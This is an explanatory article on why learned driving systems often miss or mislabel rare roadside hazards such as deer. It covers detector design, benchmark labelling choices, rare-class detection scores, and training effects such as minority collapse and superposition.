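# Rare hazards in learned driving systems: why a deer may be seen only as a generic obstacle

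## How does a driving system turn sensor readings into objects?

A car that steers or brakes by itself relies on a description of the road that its software computes many times a second. The description lists the objects around the car, where each one is, how fast it is moving and usually what kind of object it is. Engineers train much of this software on recorded examples, and it works best on objects that are common in the recordings, such as cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. Deer, horse-drawn carriages and mattresses fallen from a roof rack appear far less often. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a noticeable share of what happens on roads. Engineers call this collection the long tail.

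How much a missed deer matters depends on who is driving. Driving automation is usually classified by SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task within conditions set by its maker, as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. At levels 1 and 2, driver assistance may steer, brake and accelerate, but the human remains responsible. Even a highly capable system can count as driver assistance. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive an entire trip to a chosen destination but requires the person in the driver's seat to remain responsible and be ready to take over at any instant.

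Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes by itself when its software computes that a collision is imminent, and does no other driving. The SAE standard excludes it from driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment, although a chart from SAE (2022) lists it under level 0, next to blind-spot warning. One car may have several of these functions.

Driving systems differ in whether a person is also watching the road and can brake for a deer. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi has no brake pedal. A driver supervising the software may spot the deer before the software does. With automatic emergency braking (AEB) alone, the human does all the driving and the software brakes only at the last moment.

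### One deer, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a country road at dusk, and a deer stands 80 metres ahead, two metres outside the lane. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 45 metres to stop. To stop before reaching the deer, it must start braking within 35 metres, or 1.4 seconds.

In a modular system, the traditional design, separate programs run in sequence, starting with sensing. A camera records the deer's colour and texture. Lidar times laser pulses to measure the distance to the surfaces they hit, and radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed, even through rain or fog. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares lidar to a wireframe and the camera to a layer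 of meaning on top of it. At this stage the system has a brownish patch of pixels, a small cluster of lidar points and perhaps a weak radar echo from something standing still, but it has not yet identified a deer.

In the perception stage, a detector, usually a neural network, takes in the camera image and outputs rectangular boxes, each with scores for the classes on the detector's list. The raw output is typically about a thousand candidate boxes, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, which engineers usually choose to give the best results on a test set of familiar objects. If the deer's best box falls below the threshold, the rest of the system gets no evidence of the deer from the camera.

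The system normally classifies each object in the same pass, using the class with the highest score as the label. Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames, so half a second of video yields one stationary object instead of fifteen separate ones.

Path prediction, the first step where the label matters, forecasts where the object will be over the next several seconds. A mailbox will stay where it is, but a deer standing just as still may bolt, and at 8 metres per second it would reach a lane two metres away in a quarter of a second. The planner compares the forecast with the paths the car could take and chooses one, and the control software converts that path into steering and brake commands. If the forecast is that the object will stay off the lane, the planner has no reason to slow down, but if it includes a possible leap, a cautious planner slows early, while 1.4 seconds are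 still available.

These programs pass little information to one another. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, without the surrounding scene. The camera may have captured the deer's raised head, or a second deer in the ditch behind it, but neither detail reaches the planner. Errors also carry forward, because each program treats the previous one's output as correct. The advantage is that engineers can inspect the system after a failure and find which step lost the deer.

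### Labelled examples and the fixed list

A detector learns its classes from pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around each object and chosen its class from a list. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) represents each annotation as a box *b* and a class *c*, where *c* is a number from 1 to *C*. Training repeatedly runs the network on these pictures and adjusts its internal numbers until its boxes and labels come close to the annotators', without adding any classes to the list.

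A closed-set classifier is one that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, and Zhang and colleagues report that most deployed object detectors follow this closed-set pattern. The arithmetic of the last step shows the difficulty. In a common design the network computes a raw score *z* for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

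The probabilities always add up to one. If a network with only three classes gives a deer raw scores of 3 for cyclist, 2 for pedestrian and 0 for car, the output is 71% cyclist, 26% pedestrian and under 4% car. Lowering all three scores by seven, as might happen with an object that doesn't much resemble any of the classes, leaves the output exactly the same, because only the differences between scores count. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) reports that a closed-set network shown a new kind of object in many cases returns a known class with high confidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argues that a model should be able to answer "I don't know", and adds that most models in practical use cannot.

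Unlike plain classifiers, detectors are also trained to ignore background, meaning everything in the picture that is not on the list, so they can easily treat an unfamiliar object as background. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a standard detector on 890 everyday photographs containing both known and unknown objects. They compared the spread of confidence scores for known objects, unknown objects and background, using a distance that is zero when two sets of scores match. The scores for unknown objects were much closer to those for background (a distance of 0.126) than to those for known objects (0.405).

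The usual fix is a catch-all class, such as "other", "unknown" or "general object", for anything that fits none of the named classes. Annotators can label odd objects "other" so that the network learns it like any other class, which should work best for objects resembling the ones they labeled. Alternatively, the software can pick out unusual objects after the network has assigned the named classes. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar data, a network assigns each lidar point to one of 19 named classes, a further calculation scores how anomalous the point is, and any point scoring above a fixed threshold moves to an extra "outlier" class. If the threshold is too low, parts of ordinary cars become outliers, and if it is too high, a deer mislabeled as a cyclist keeps that label.

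Either way, the label only records what the object is not. A deer, a tarpaulin and a concrete block can all carry it, and they have no way of moving in common. (Occupancy prediction, which estimates which small volumes of space are filled, does without the label altogether.)

### When one network learns every step

An end-to-end network is trained as a whole to output driving actions, such as what a human driver did with the wheel and pedals in the same situation. Corrections pass backwards from that output through every layer to the sensor input. Nobody has to define "deer" as a category. If the drivers in the recordings slow down for deer often enough, the network may form an unnamed internal pattern that responds to deer, but it may not if they rarely do.

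The idea goes back to at least 1989, when ALVINN, a research system that Kapse describes, passed a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser range image through 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction, without listing any objects. Many current systems have more internal structure. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that skip perception and motion prediction from methods that learn object detection or occupancy as side tasks. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider the term "end-to-end" overloaded. They call a system end-to-end when its parts learn together to improve the final plan, and such a system may well still represent recognisable objects internally.

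Waymo's cars use a mixture of this sort. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects, partly so that a separate program can check each planned path. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the fast part of that model splits the scene into dozens of items, including traffic cones and fire hydrants. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further towards one network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo competes with these companies, and its own post on the subject gives no crash figures comparing the two designs, so its claim is best read as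 an informed engineering opinion.

Dropping the labels removes one kind of mistake about the deer, but examples of deer are still scarce. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about end-to-end driving, yet they concede that when networks learn by imitation, rare cases are sparse or absent in the data and human drivers react to them inconsistently. They suggest a second round of training, partly in simulation, to compensate.

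### Four fates of the deer

The system may fail to detect the deer on the shoulder. It may detect the deer but mistake it for a familiar kind of object or put it in a catch-all class. It may also recognise the deer correctly but forecast its movement badly.

Montoya and colleagues measured how often the first three happen to unknown objects in photographs. They trained a widely used detector, YOLOv8, once on everyday pictures with 20 named classes (including dog, cat, horse and cow) and once on BDD100k, a collection of driving images. Then they showed it objects outside its list and applied several methods for flagging unknowns. These are the results for the simplest method. The "not detected" column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

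| Training pictures | Unknown objects | Not detected | Taken for a known class | Flagged as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Similar to known classes (fox, bear, zebra) | 56.7% | 32.3% | 11.0% |
| Everyday | Dissimilar | 75.6% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| Driving | Very dissimilar | 94.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

Unknown objects that resemble a known class are easier to detect but also easier to mislabel. The last row does not give a miss rate for real roads, because the test used general photographs and the researchers had removed every image containing a class the detector knew. That left no street scenes with a deer beside the traffic. A lower threshold would also let more boxes through, including more false ones. Still, in all three rows, the most common outcome for an unknown object was no detection.

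Some wrong labels do more harm than others. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, told Marketplace (2017) that engineers had already worked hard on deer and moose, which are big and comparatively slow. Kangaroos were harder because they change shape as they hop, and a vision system might confuse one with a plastic bag in the wind. Labeling a kangaroo as a cow would at least make the car slow down, whereas a planner may reasonably drive through an object labeled as a bag.

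Danny Shapiro, then senior director of automotive at the chipmaker NVIDIA, described the catch-all outcome in a November 2019 news story, *What self-driving cars can't recognize*. Experts in the story gave the example of a deer, a moose and a cow, all rust-coloured, four-legged mammals that a driver might meet at the roadside. Human drivers know that the three behave differently. Shapiro said that a system never trained on such an animal would register that "there's something here" but would have "no idea how it's going to behave".

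Shapiro's remark was about the systems of 2019, which the story describes as comparing new objects with a store of labelled reference images. Waymo's current model adds a vision-language network, which uses general knowledge from outside driving to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. The remark also assumes that the system registers something. That is reasonable for lidar, because a laser pulse bounces off a deer whether or not anybody has labelled one. Judging by the table, it is less safe to assume for a detector that uses only camera images.

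Even with the right label, a system may forecast an object's movement badly. If its list has a single class "animal", deer, moose and cows all get the same forecast, which is unlikely to suit all three. A class "deer" helps only if the recordings show deer leaping as well as standing. The same problem can arise with pedestrians. Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that the test car, which hit her in Tempe, Arizona, had no programming for jaywalkers. Even the label "pedestrian" would therefore not have produced a forecast of her path across the road.

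## How rare are animals in driving data, and do they get a label?

The insurer State Farm estimates in *How likely are you to have an animal collision?* that there were more than 1.6 million US insurance claims for animal collisions between July 2025 and June 2026, and that a driver's chance of such a collision over the year was 1 in 145. State Farm (2025) attributed more than 1.1 million of the previous year's 1.7 million claims to deer.

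Per mile, the same collisions are very rare. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are about 0.5 claims per million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 14,000 miles a year would average one claim in nearly 150 years. Crashes serious enough for a police report are rarer still. Potter's *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year* cites AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures for 2020 to 2024 of 353,800 such crashes a year, or about 0.11 per million miles, with 49,725 injuries and 277 deaths.

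A car passes many more deer than it hits, so recordings of ordinary driving contain more deer than these rates suggest. But the deer are spread unevenly across seasons and places. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Losses due to animal strikes* (2024) shows that claims are more than three times as frequent in November as in August. State Farm's odds are far worse in West Virginia (1 in 46) than in the country as a whole. A company that records mostly in cities or in summer can collect many miles of driving that contain very few deer.

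### How a class drops off the list

A deer in a recording becomes a training example of a deer only if an annotator labels it and the researchers keep the label.

One of the main public collections for training and comparing detectors is nuScenes, a set of camera, lidar and radar recordings from Boston and Singapore. Its annotators worked with 23 classes, and "animal" was one of them. The standard nuScenes detection benchmark, which researchers use to rank their detectors, has only ten. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, explain that the benchmark deals with rare classes in two ways, by ignoring them or by merging them into a broader class. This is what happens to the main labels:

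| Treatment in the benchmark | nuScenes labels |
|---|---|
| Kept | car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic cone, barrier |
| Merged into "pedestrian" | adult, child, construction worker, police officer |
| Left out | animal, debris, stroller, emergency vehicle, bicycle rack, personal mobility (such as scooters), pushable or pullable objects (such as shopping carts and bins) |

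Adults far outnumber children in the recordings, so the "pedestrian" score is close to the score for adults, and a detector can miss most of the children without lowering the "pedestrian" score much. Animals are not scored, so a team that wants a high rank has no reason to work on detecting them.

Ma and colleagues set out to measure how well detectors find the classes that this benchmark doesn't score separately. They retrained existing detectors on 18 classes, including children, strollers and debris, but "animal" was not one of them.

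In *SalienDet*, Ding, Zhang and Eskandarian (2023) excluded the "animal" class from nuImages, the image-only part of nuScenes, because it had very few instances and because drivers rarely encounter animals. They also merged bicycles with bicycle racks, debris with pushable objects, and emergency vehicles with cars. After these changes, the smallest class in the training set was "trailer", with 3,285 labelled examples, compared with 202,947 for "car". They also dropped "train", which had 179 examples, from the BDD100K dataset.

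This exclusion is odd because *SalienDet* is about detecting unknown objects. To create unknowns, Ding and colleagues withheld the labels of familiar classes such as buses, trucks and traffic cones. They then tested whether a detector could find these objects with the help of a saliency map, an extra image layer that highlights whatever stands out from its surroundings. The system also used 500 images in which every class was labelled. The results show how well the method finds a bus without being taught the class "bus", but not whether it would find a deer.

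Dropping tiny classes makes statistical sense. A detector learns little from a few dozen examples, and researchers would learn almost nothing from its score, which would depend on a handful of pictures. But the published average then looks like a score for everything on the road when it covers only the common classes.

Other datasets never had an animal label. BDD100K has ten classes, including traffic lights and traffic signs, but none for animals. KITTI, an older dataset, has eight, including a catch-all class called "misc" for things like trailers. The Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo publishes for outside researchers, was not useful to Ma and colleagues because it labels only three common classes (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists). But the software in Waymo's own cars distinguishes dozens of kinds of item.

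### What annotators found when they checked every picture

An animal may appear in a dataset's images without having a label. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a project of Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, annotators searched 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets, including nuScenes, KITTI and BDD100K, for 90 rare classes. They spent an average of more than a minute on each image and drew more than 513,000 boxes over eight months.

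Eight of the 90 classes are for real animals: cat, cow, deer, dog, donkey, horse, sheep and wildlife. Another five are for animal statues. A catch-all class, "Animal-Real-Other", is outside the official 90.

The annotators found 80 of the 90 rare classes in BDD100K, which originally had labels for only ten classes. A detector trained on the original labels was therefore trained to treat many of these rare objects as background.

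Under the new labels, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one image in 1,380. Some appear in fewer than 50. Rare classes are usually more common in collections of road hazards, because the makers select unusual scenes in advance. In CODA, a well-known collection of this kind, rare classes are often about ten times as frequent as in SearchAD.

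### Searching for deer

An engineer who wants more images of deer for training has to find them in recordings that nobody has labelled. Checking every image by hand, as in SearchAD, is too slow for a company with millions of them. The engineer can instead use a search model, usually a network trained on pictures and their captions. The query can be text ("a cow next to the street") or a few example pictures. The model converts each image and the query into lists of numbers, then ranks the images by how closely their numbers match those of the query.

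Embacher and colleagues scored these rankings by average precision, which is high when the right images come near the top. The calculation goes down the ranked list, stops at each right image and notes what share of the images so far were right. The average precision is the mean of those shares. Suppose that three images in a collection show deer and that a search ranks them 1st, 5th and 73rd:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{5}+\frac{3}{73}\right) \approx 48\%$$

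Averaged over all 90 classes, the best text search scored 14.3% out of a possible 100%, and the best search by example pictures scored 8.3%. Further training on SearchAD's labels helped a little, raising one model's text search score from 9.1% to 12.1%.

Before the extra training, that same model did much better on large objects, scoring 13.5% on the largest third and 1.5% on the smallest third. The best text-search model compares the query with thousands of small patches of a high-resolution image, which helps with small objects. Several of the others condense the whole image into one summary. When the query was a cow, each of the eight text-search models wrongly included at least one traffic sign with a picture of a cow in its top five results.

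Deer did better than most classes, with text-search scores between about 7% and 48% depending on the model. But the test set of about 79,000 images probably contains only three with a deer large enough to count. Six of the eight models that searched by example scored between 33.3% and 33.7% for deer, which is what the formula gives if there are three correct images, with one ranked first and the other two far down the list. Moving one more of the three to the top can raise the score by almost 33 percentage points, so these scores are weak evidence that deer are easy to find.

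The weakness of these searches is a problem for carmakers that hope to gather rare examples from customers' cars. Embacher and colleagues consider this infeasible without a filter that recognises the wanted objects. If they are right, an engineer needs a fairly good deer recogniser to collect the pictures for training one.

### What detectors score on rare classes

Ma and colleagues measured how much worse detectors do on rare labelled classes. They sorted their 18 nuScenes classes by number of labelled objects. The common classes have more than 50,000 objects each, while the rare ones (child, police officer, stroller, debris, emergency vehicle and personal mobility) have fewer than 5,000.

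Their measure, mean average precision (mAP), works much like the search score, but it ranks the detector's boxes by confidence. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre. The researchers repeat the calculation with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and average the results, first for each class and then across classes. A detector that found every object and added no false boxes would score 100.

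CCF, a detector published in 2026 that uses both camera and lidar, scored 79.8 on the common classes and 9.2 on the rare ones. It was trained on all 18 classes, so missing labels don't explain the gap. The rare objects were often mistaken for the most common member of their group. Ma and colleagues examined one of their own systems and found that it tended to label rare vehicles as cars and rare kinds of pedestrian as adults.

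### Combining camera and lidar late

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is based on a difference between lidar and cameras. A lidar detector is good at detecting and locating objects but poor at identifying them. Even people struggle to pick out a stroller in a cloud of lidar points. A camera detector is better at identifying objects but misjudges their distance. It can also learn from far more labelled examples, because drawing a flat box on a photograph is much cheaper than fitting a three-dimensional one to lidar data.

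Many systems train one network on both sensors together. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software combines only their finished results:

1. It projects each three-dimensional lidar box onto the camera image and looks for a camera box that overlaps it.
2. If a lidar box has no partner, the software keeps it but multiplies its confidence by 0.4. A camera box without a partner is discarded.
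3. If two partners have different labels, the software takes the label from the camera and the position from the lidar.
4. If they have the same label, it combines their confidence scores.

For the last step, the researchers first adjust the scores so that the two detectors' confidence levels are comparable. They then treat the sensors as independent witnesses and compute

$$p(c \mid \text{camera, lidar}) \propto \frac{p(c \mid \text{camera})\; p(c \mid \text{lidar})}{p(c)}$$

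where *c* is the class and *p(c)* is its probability before either sensor has contributed anything. Dividing by *p(c)* gives agreement more weight when the class is unlikely to begin with. In practice Ma and colleagues choose *p(c)* for each class by trying out which value gives the best score on validation data, so it need not match how often the class occurs.

They also changed the labels so that every object gets three in training: a specific one such as "child", a broader one such as "pedestrian", and the root label "object", which applies to all of them. Each label has its own yes-or-no score. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to one, so a high score for "pedestrian" does not force down the score for "child". The aim is for rare classes to benefit from features the network has learned on common ones.

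Ma and colleagues' software ignores the two broader labels after training, because otherwise it would report every car three times, as a car, a vehicle and an object. A detector could instead use the root label, "object", as a catch-all class when it could detect something confidently but not identify it. It is unclear whether this would work for a deer, since the network learns "object" only from the 18 classes.

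Together, the changes raised the rare-class score from 3.5 to 29.2:

| System, with each step added to the one before | Rare-class mAP |
|---|---|
| Lidar detector alone | 3.5 |
| Three levels of labels | 4.3 |
| Late fusion with a camera detector | 16.9 |
| Extra training pictures for the camera detector | 23.5 |
| Adjusted confidence scores | 27.1 |
| Combined scores, using the formula above | 29.2 |

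Most of the gain came from the camera detector and its additional pictures. The score for common classes also rose, from 76.4 to 80.7. When Ma and colleagues ran the system with perfect camera boxes, taken from the annotators' labels, the rare-class score rose to 73.6. The lidar had evidently been detecting many of these objects already, and the system was limited mainly by recognition in the camera image.

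The finished system still struggled with distance, scoring 37.0 on children within 30 metres of the car and 1.5 on those farther away. Beyond 30 metres, it scored zero on police officers but 40.5 on strollers. The car in the earlier deer example needs about 45 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent a collision if the detector recognises a hazard only at 30 metres. Late fusion also discards any object that only the camera detects, which can happen when another vehicle hides most of the object and the lidar misses it.

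### Partial credit for near misses

An ordinary mAP score treats all wrong labels alike, even though mistaking a child for an adult is far less dangerous than failing to see the child. Ma and colleagues therefore added two more lenient scores. If a detector labels a child "adult", the ordinary score counts a false detection of an adult. The first lenient score ignores this error because both classes belong to the "pedestrian" group. The second also ignores confusion between groups, such as a stroller taken for a car.

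The finished system's score for construction workers rises from 63.9 to 73.5 when confusion within the group is ignored, and to 76.5 when confusion between groups is ignored too. So many of the boxes it wrongly labelled "construction worker" were on other people. This scoring removes only part of the penalty for confusion, because a child labelled "adult" no longer lowers the score for adults but still counts as missed in the score for children.

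### A detector trained on 12,000 deer images

Deer are not especially hard to recognise with enough images. Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 thermal images of deer in Mars Hill, North Carolina, for *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing*. Thermal cameras record body heat, so they work in the dark, when many collisions with deer happen. A detector with "deer" as its only class reached a mean average precision of 98.8% on these images.

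That figure is not comparable with the 29.2 above. The detector had to learn one class instead of 18 and draw only two-dimensional boxes, and its test images came from the same collection as its training images. A deer in another landscape, or a moose, might be harder to detect. The camera's resolution was 256 by 192 pixels, and Puppala and colleagues name the resulting short detection range as the system's main limitation.

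## Why does training merge rare objects with common ones?

Detectors score far lower on rare classes than on common ones even when both are labelled, so missing labels only partly explain their poor performance on rare objects. Much of the remaining gap comes from training, which favours common objects in several ways.

### What the average rewards

Training needs a single number to improve. For each labelled example, the software computes a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The usual loss for classification, called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.01 when the network gives the correct class 99%, and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, and grouping the examples by class shows how much each class counts:

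$$L = \sum_k p_k L_k$$

Here *p* is a class's share of the examples and *L* with the subscript *k* is the average loss within that class.

Suppose half of the labelled objects are cars and one in 100,000 is a deer. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 1% for every deer, the deer add 0.000046 to the average loss. Raising the probability of the correct label for cars from 99.0% to 99.1% lowers the average loss by 0.0005, about eleven times as much as raising it to 100% for every deer.

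Gradient descent, the basic training method, calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the average loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A class with share *p* contributes roughly a fraction *p* of that adjustment. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024) illustrates the effect with a toy problem in which every class is equally easy and has its own weight. After *t* steps of size α, the remaining error for a class is (1 − α*p*)<sup>*t*</sup> times its starting value. With a step size of 2, the error for cars disappears in one step, while the error for deer takes about 34,700 steps to halve. Larger steps would not help because they would make training unstable for the cars.

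Kunstner and colleagues also tried this on real images. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. They made the new images by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. The rare classes together made up half of the data. Plain gradient descent learned the ten common classes but made almost no progress on the rare ones.

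Cars look alike, so thousands of pictures of cars push the same weights in the same direction. Rarity alone would not cause a rare object to be merged with common ones, because if no two images had anything in common, gradient descent would learn each one separately and belonging to a large class would bring no advantage.

### Broad distinctions come first

Frequency also affects the order in which a network learns. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network simple enough to solve with pen and paper. The network has one hidden layer between input and output, and every layer only multiplies and adds. Given an item such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, it learns to predict properties such as "can move" or "can fly".

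Such a network first learns to separate animals from plants, and only later birds from fish and trees from flowers. The broader distinction comes first because it accounts for more of the data: "can move" applies to both the canary and the fish, while "can fly" applies only to the canary. Saxe and colleagues show that the time needed to learn a distinction is roughly inversely proportional to its strength in the data.

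The simplest case with unequal frequencies shows how large the delays can get. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each class has its own input unit and its own output unit, so the classes have nothing in common.
- The two weights that connect a class's input to its output, through the hidden layer, start out small and equal.
- The learning rate is low enough that the effects of single examples average out.

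If each of the two weights is *w*, the connection has strength *u* = *w*², which is 0 when the network knows nothing about the class and 1 when it has learned it. The error, 1 − *u*, turns up in a fraction *p* of the examples, and it reaches each weight multiplied by the other weight. So each weight grows at the rate *pw*(1 − *u*)/τ, which gives

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2p\,u(1-u)$$

where τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate and the number of examples. Going from *u* = 0.001 to *u* = 0.5 takes τ/(2*p*) × ln 999, or about 3.45τ/*p*. That is 35τ for a class with a share of 0.1, and 345,000τ for a class with a share of 0.00001.

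In a dataset of 100,000 examples, with a learning rate of 0.01, the network half learns the common class before it has seen 4% of the data. The rare class has a single example and needs 345 passes through the whole dataset to get that far. For most of that time its progress is invisible, because each of its two weights grows very slowly while the other is tiny. When the common class reaches 99%, after about 58τ, the rare one has risen only from 0.001 to 0.001001.

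In this case the classes have no patterns in common, but real obstacles do. A deer, a cow, a pedestrian and a rubbish bin all stand up from the road surface and hide what is behind them. If a shared pattern like this appears in 30% of the examples, and its weights can be treated separately from the rest, the same formula gives a learning time of 12τ, compared with 345,000τ for a pattern found only in deer. For nearly all of that longer time, the network can respond to a deer as an obstacle but has not yet learned what is specific to deer.

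During such an interval the network may also make errors it did not make at the start. In one of Saxe and colleagues' examples, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly grows stronger before it weakens. The network learns that salmon belong with canaries before it learns how the two differ, so it attributes some of the canary's properties to the salmon. A path predictor might make the same kind of error with a deer, predicting that it will move as the objects it has been grouped with typically do.

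Some categories are too faint to be learned at all. Saxe and colleagues looked at a group of items that tend to share certain features, hidden among many other items and features, and derived a number they call category coherence:

$$C = \frac{(a-b)^2}{b(1-b)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

The group has *K<sub>o</sub>* of the *N<sub>o</sub>* items and *K<sub>f</sub>* characteristic features out of *N<sub>f</sub>*. Each characteristic feature occurs with probability *a* inside the group and *b* outside it. If the group's coherence, *C*, is 1 or less, the network does not learn it as a category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, a group of 40 items with 40 characteristic features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. If the group has only 30 items, its coherence falls to 0.95 and the network does not learn it.

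Real detectors are not linear, and engineers rarely train them with plain gradient descent, so these times don't predict how long any car's detector would take to learn. The order of learning seems to apply more broadly. Saxe and colleagues compare their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which also separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish.

### When rare classes get the same output

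More training does not always separate the rare classes. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, called its output vector. To compute a class's score, the layer multiplies each weight by the matching feature, a number from the previous layer, and adds up the results. If two classes have the same output vector, they always get the same score, apart from any fixed offset.

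When every class has the same number of examples, long training leads to a regular arrangement called neural collapse. The features of all training pictures in a class become nearly identical and line up with that class's output vector, and the output vectors of different classes point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two output vectors is −1/9.

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when some classes have many more examples than others. It considers *K<sub>A</sub>* common classes with *n<sub>A</sub>* examples each and *K<sub>B</sub>* rare classes with *n<sub>B</sub>* examples each, with an imbalance ratio *R* = *n<sub>A</sub>*/*n<sub>B</sub>*. To make the problem tractable, the paper replaces everything below the last layer with features that can take any value, within a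 limit on the total size of the features and output vectors. The limit stands in for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

They proved that as *R* grows without bound, the differences between the output vectors of the rare classes shrink to zero. In their calculations, the vectors already coincided at a finite ratio, an effect they named minority collapse. Because the size of the vectors is limited, training lowers the average loss most by spreading the common classes apart, while separating the rare classes from each other reduces it only slightly.

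After minority collapse, the network gives all rare classes the same probability as one another for any picture. If deer, strollers and horse-drawn carriages were the rare classes, their three labels would act as a single, unintended class. Rare objects can also merge with common ones. In Fang and colleagues' tests at a ratio of 1,000, accuracy on rare classes sometimes fell below 10% because the networks labelled many pictures of rare classes as common ones.

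These tests trained two standard networks, VGG and ResNet, on small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). The researchers kept all the pictures of three, five or seven classes and removed pictures from the others. Minority collapse appeared, but sometimes only when the imbalance was extreme. With seven common CIFAR10 classes, a ResNet's vectors for the rare classes coincided fully at a ratio of 5,000, which left one training picture per rare class. The angles between those vectors had begun to shrink at much lower ratios.

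The ratio at which the collapse happens depends strongly on the size penalty. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived a condition for a similar simplified model:

$$R \ge \frac{1}{K_A}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n_B}} - K_B\right)$$

where λ combines the penalties on the output vectors and on the features. With five common classes, five rare ones, 100 examples per rare class and λ = 0.005, the rare classes merge at a ratio of only 3. Hong and Ling's experiments with a ResNet on CIFAR10 confirmed this threshold. A penalty one-tenth as strong would raise it to 39. They also showed that if the penalty gets weaker in proportion as the dataset grows, the output vectors approach the regular arrangement even though the ratio stays the same. So a driving dataset with a thousand cars for every deer need not produce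 minority collapse, and an engineer can change the settings that make it likely.

### Is there room for a deer feature?

The layers before the last one can hold only a limited amount of information, so a feature useful for recognising deer competes for space with every other feature.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this competition in a small network that squeezes a long list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to restore the original:

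$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error for each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. If a column has length zero, the network has dropped that feature. If a column is at right angles to all the others, its feature has its own direction. In the remaining case, called superposition, features share space by pointing in overlapping directions, which causes some interference.

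Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features with only two numbers. Which features it stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rarely active features can share the space because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

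Elhage and colleagues' main experiments don't show that being rare helps the deer, because they gave all features the same frequency and varied only their importance. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, kept importance equal and varied both frequency and the width of the network (how many numbers *h* contains). In narrow networks, frequent features were the most likely to be represented. As width increased, the network added features roughly from most to least frequent, and above a critical width it represented all of them.

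If a network drops a feature, it makes an error each time the feature appears, so dropping a rare feature adds little to the total error. Keeping the feature causes interference, which weakens as the network gets wider. When all features are equally frequent, the critical width grows almost in proportion to the number of features active at once but only slowly with the total number. With 50 active at a time, doubling the total from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the critical width by about 13%. This is encouraging for rare objects, since a road scene contains only a few of the thousands of things that could be in it. However, Guo and colleagues found that unequal frequencies raise the critical width.

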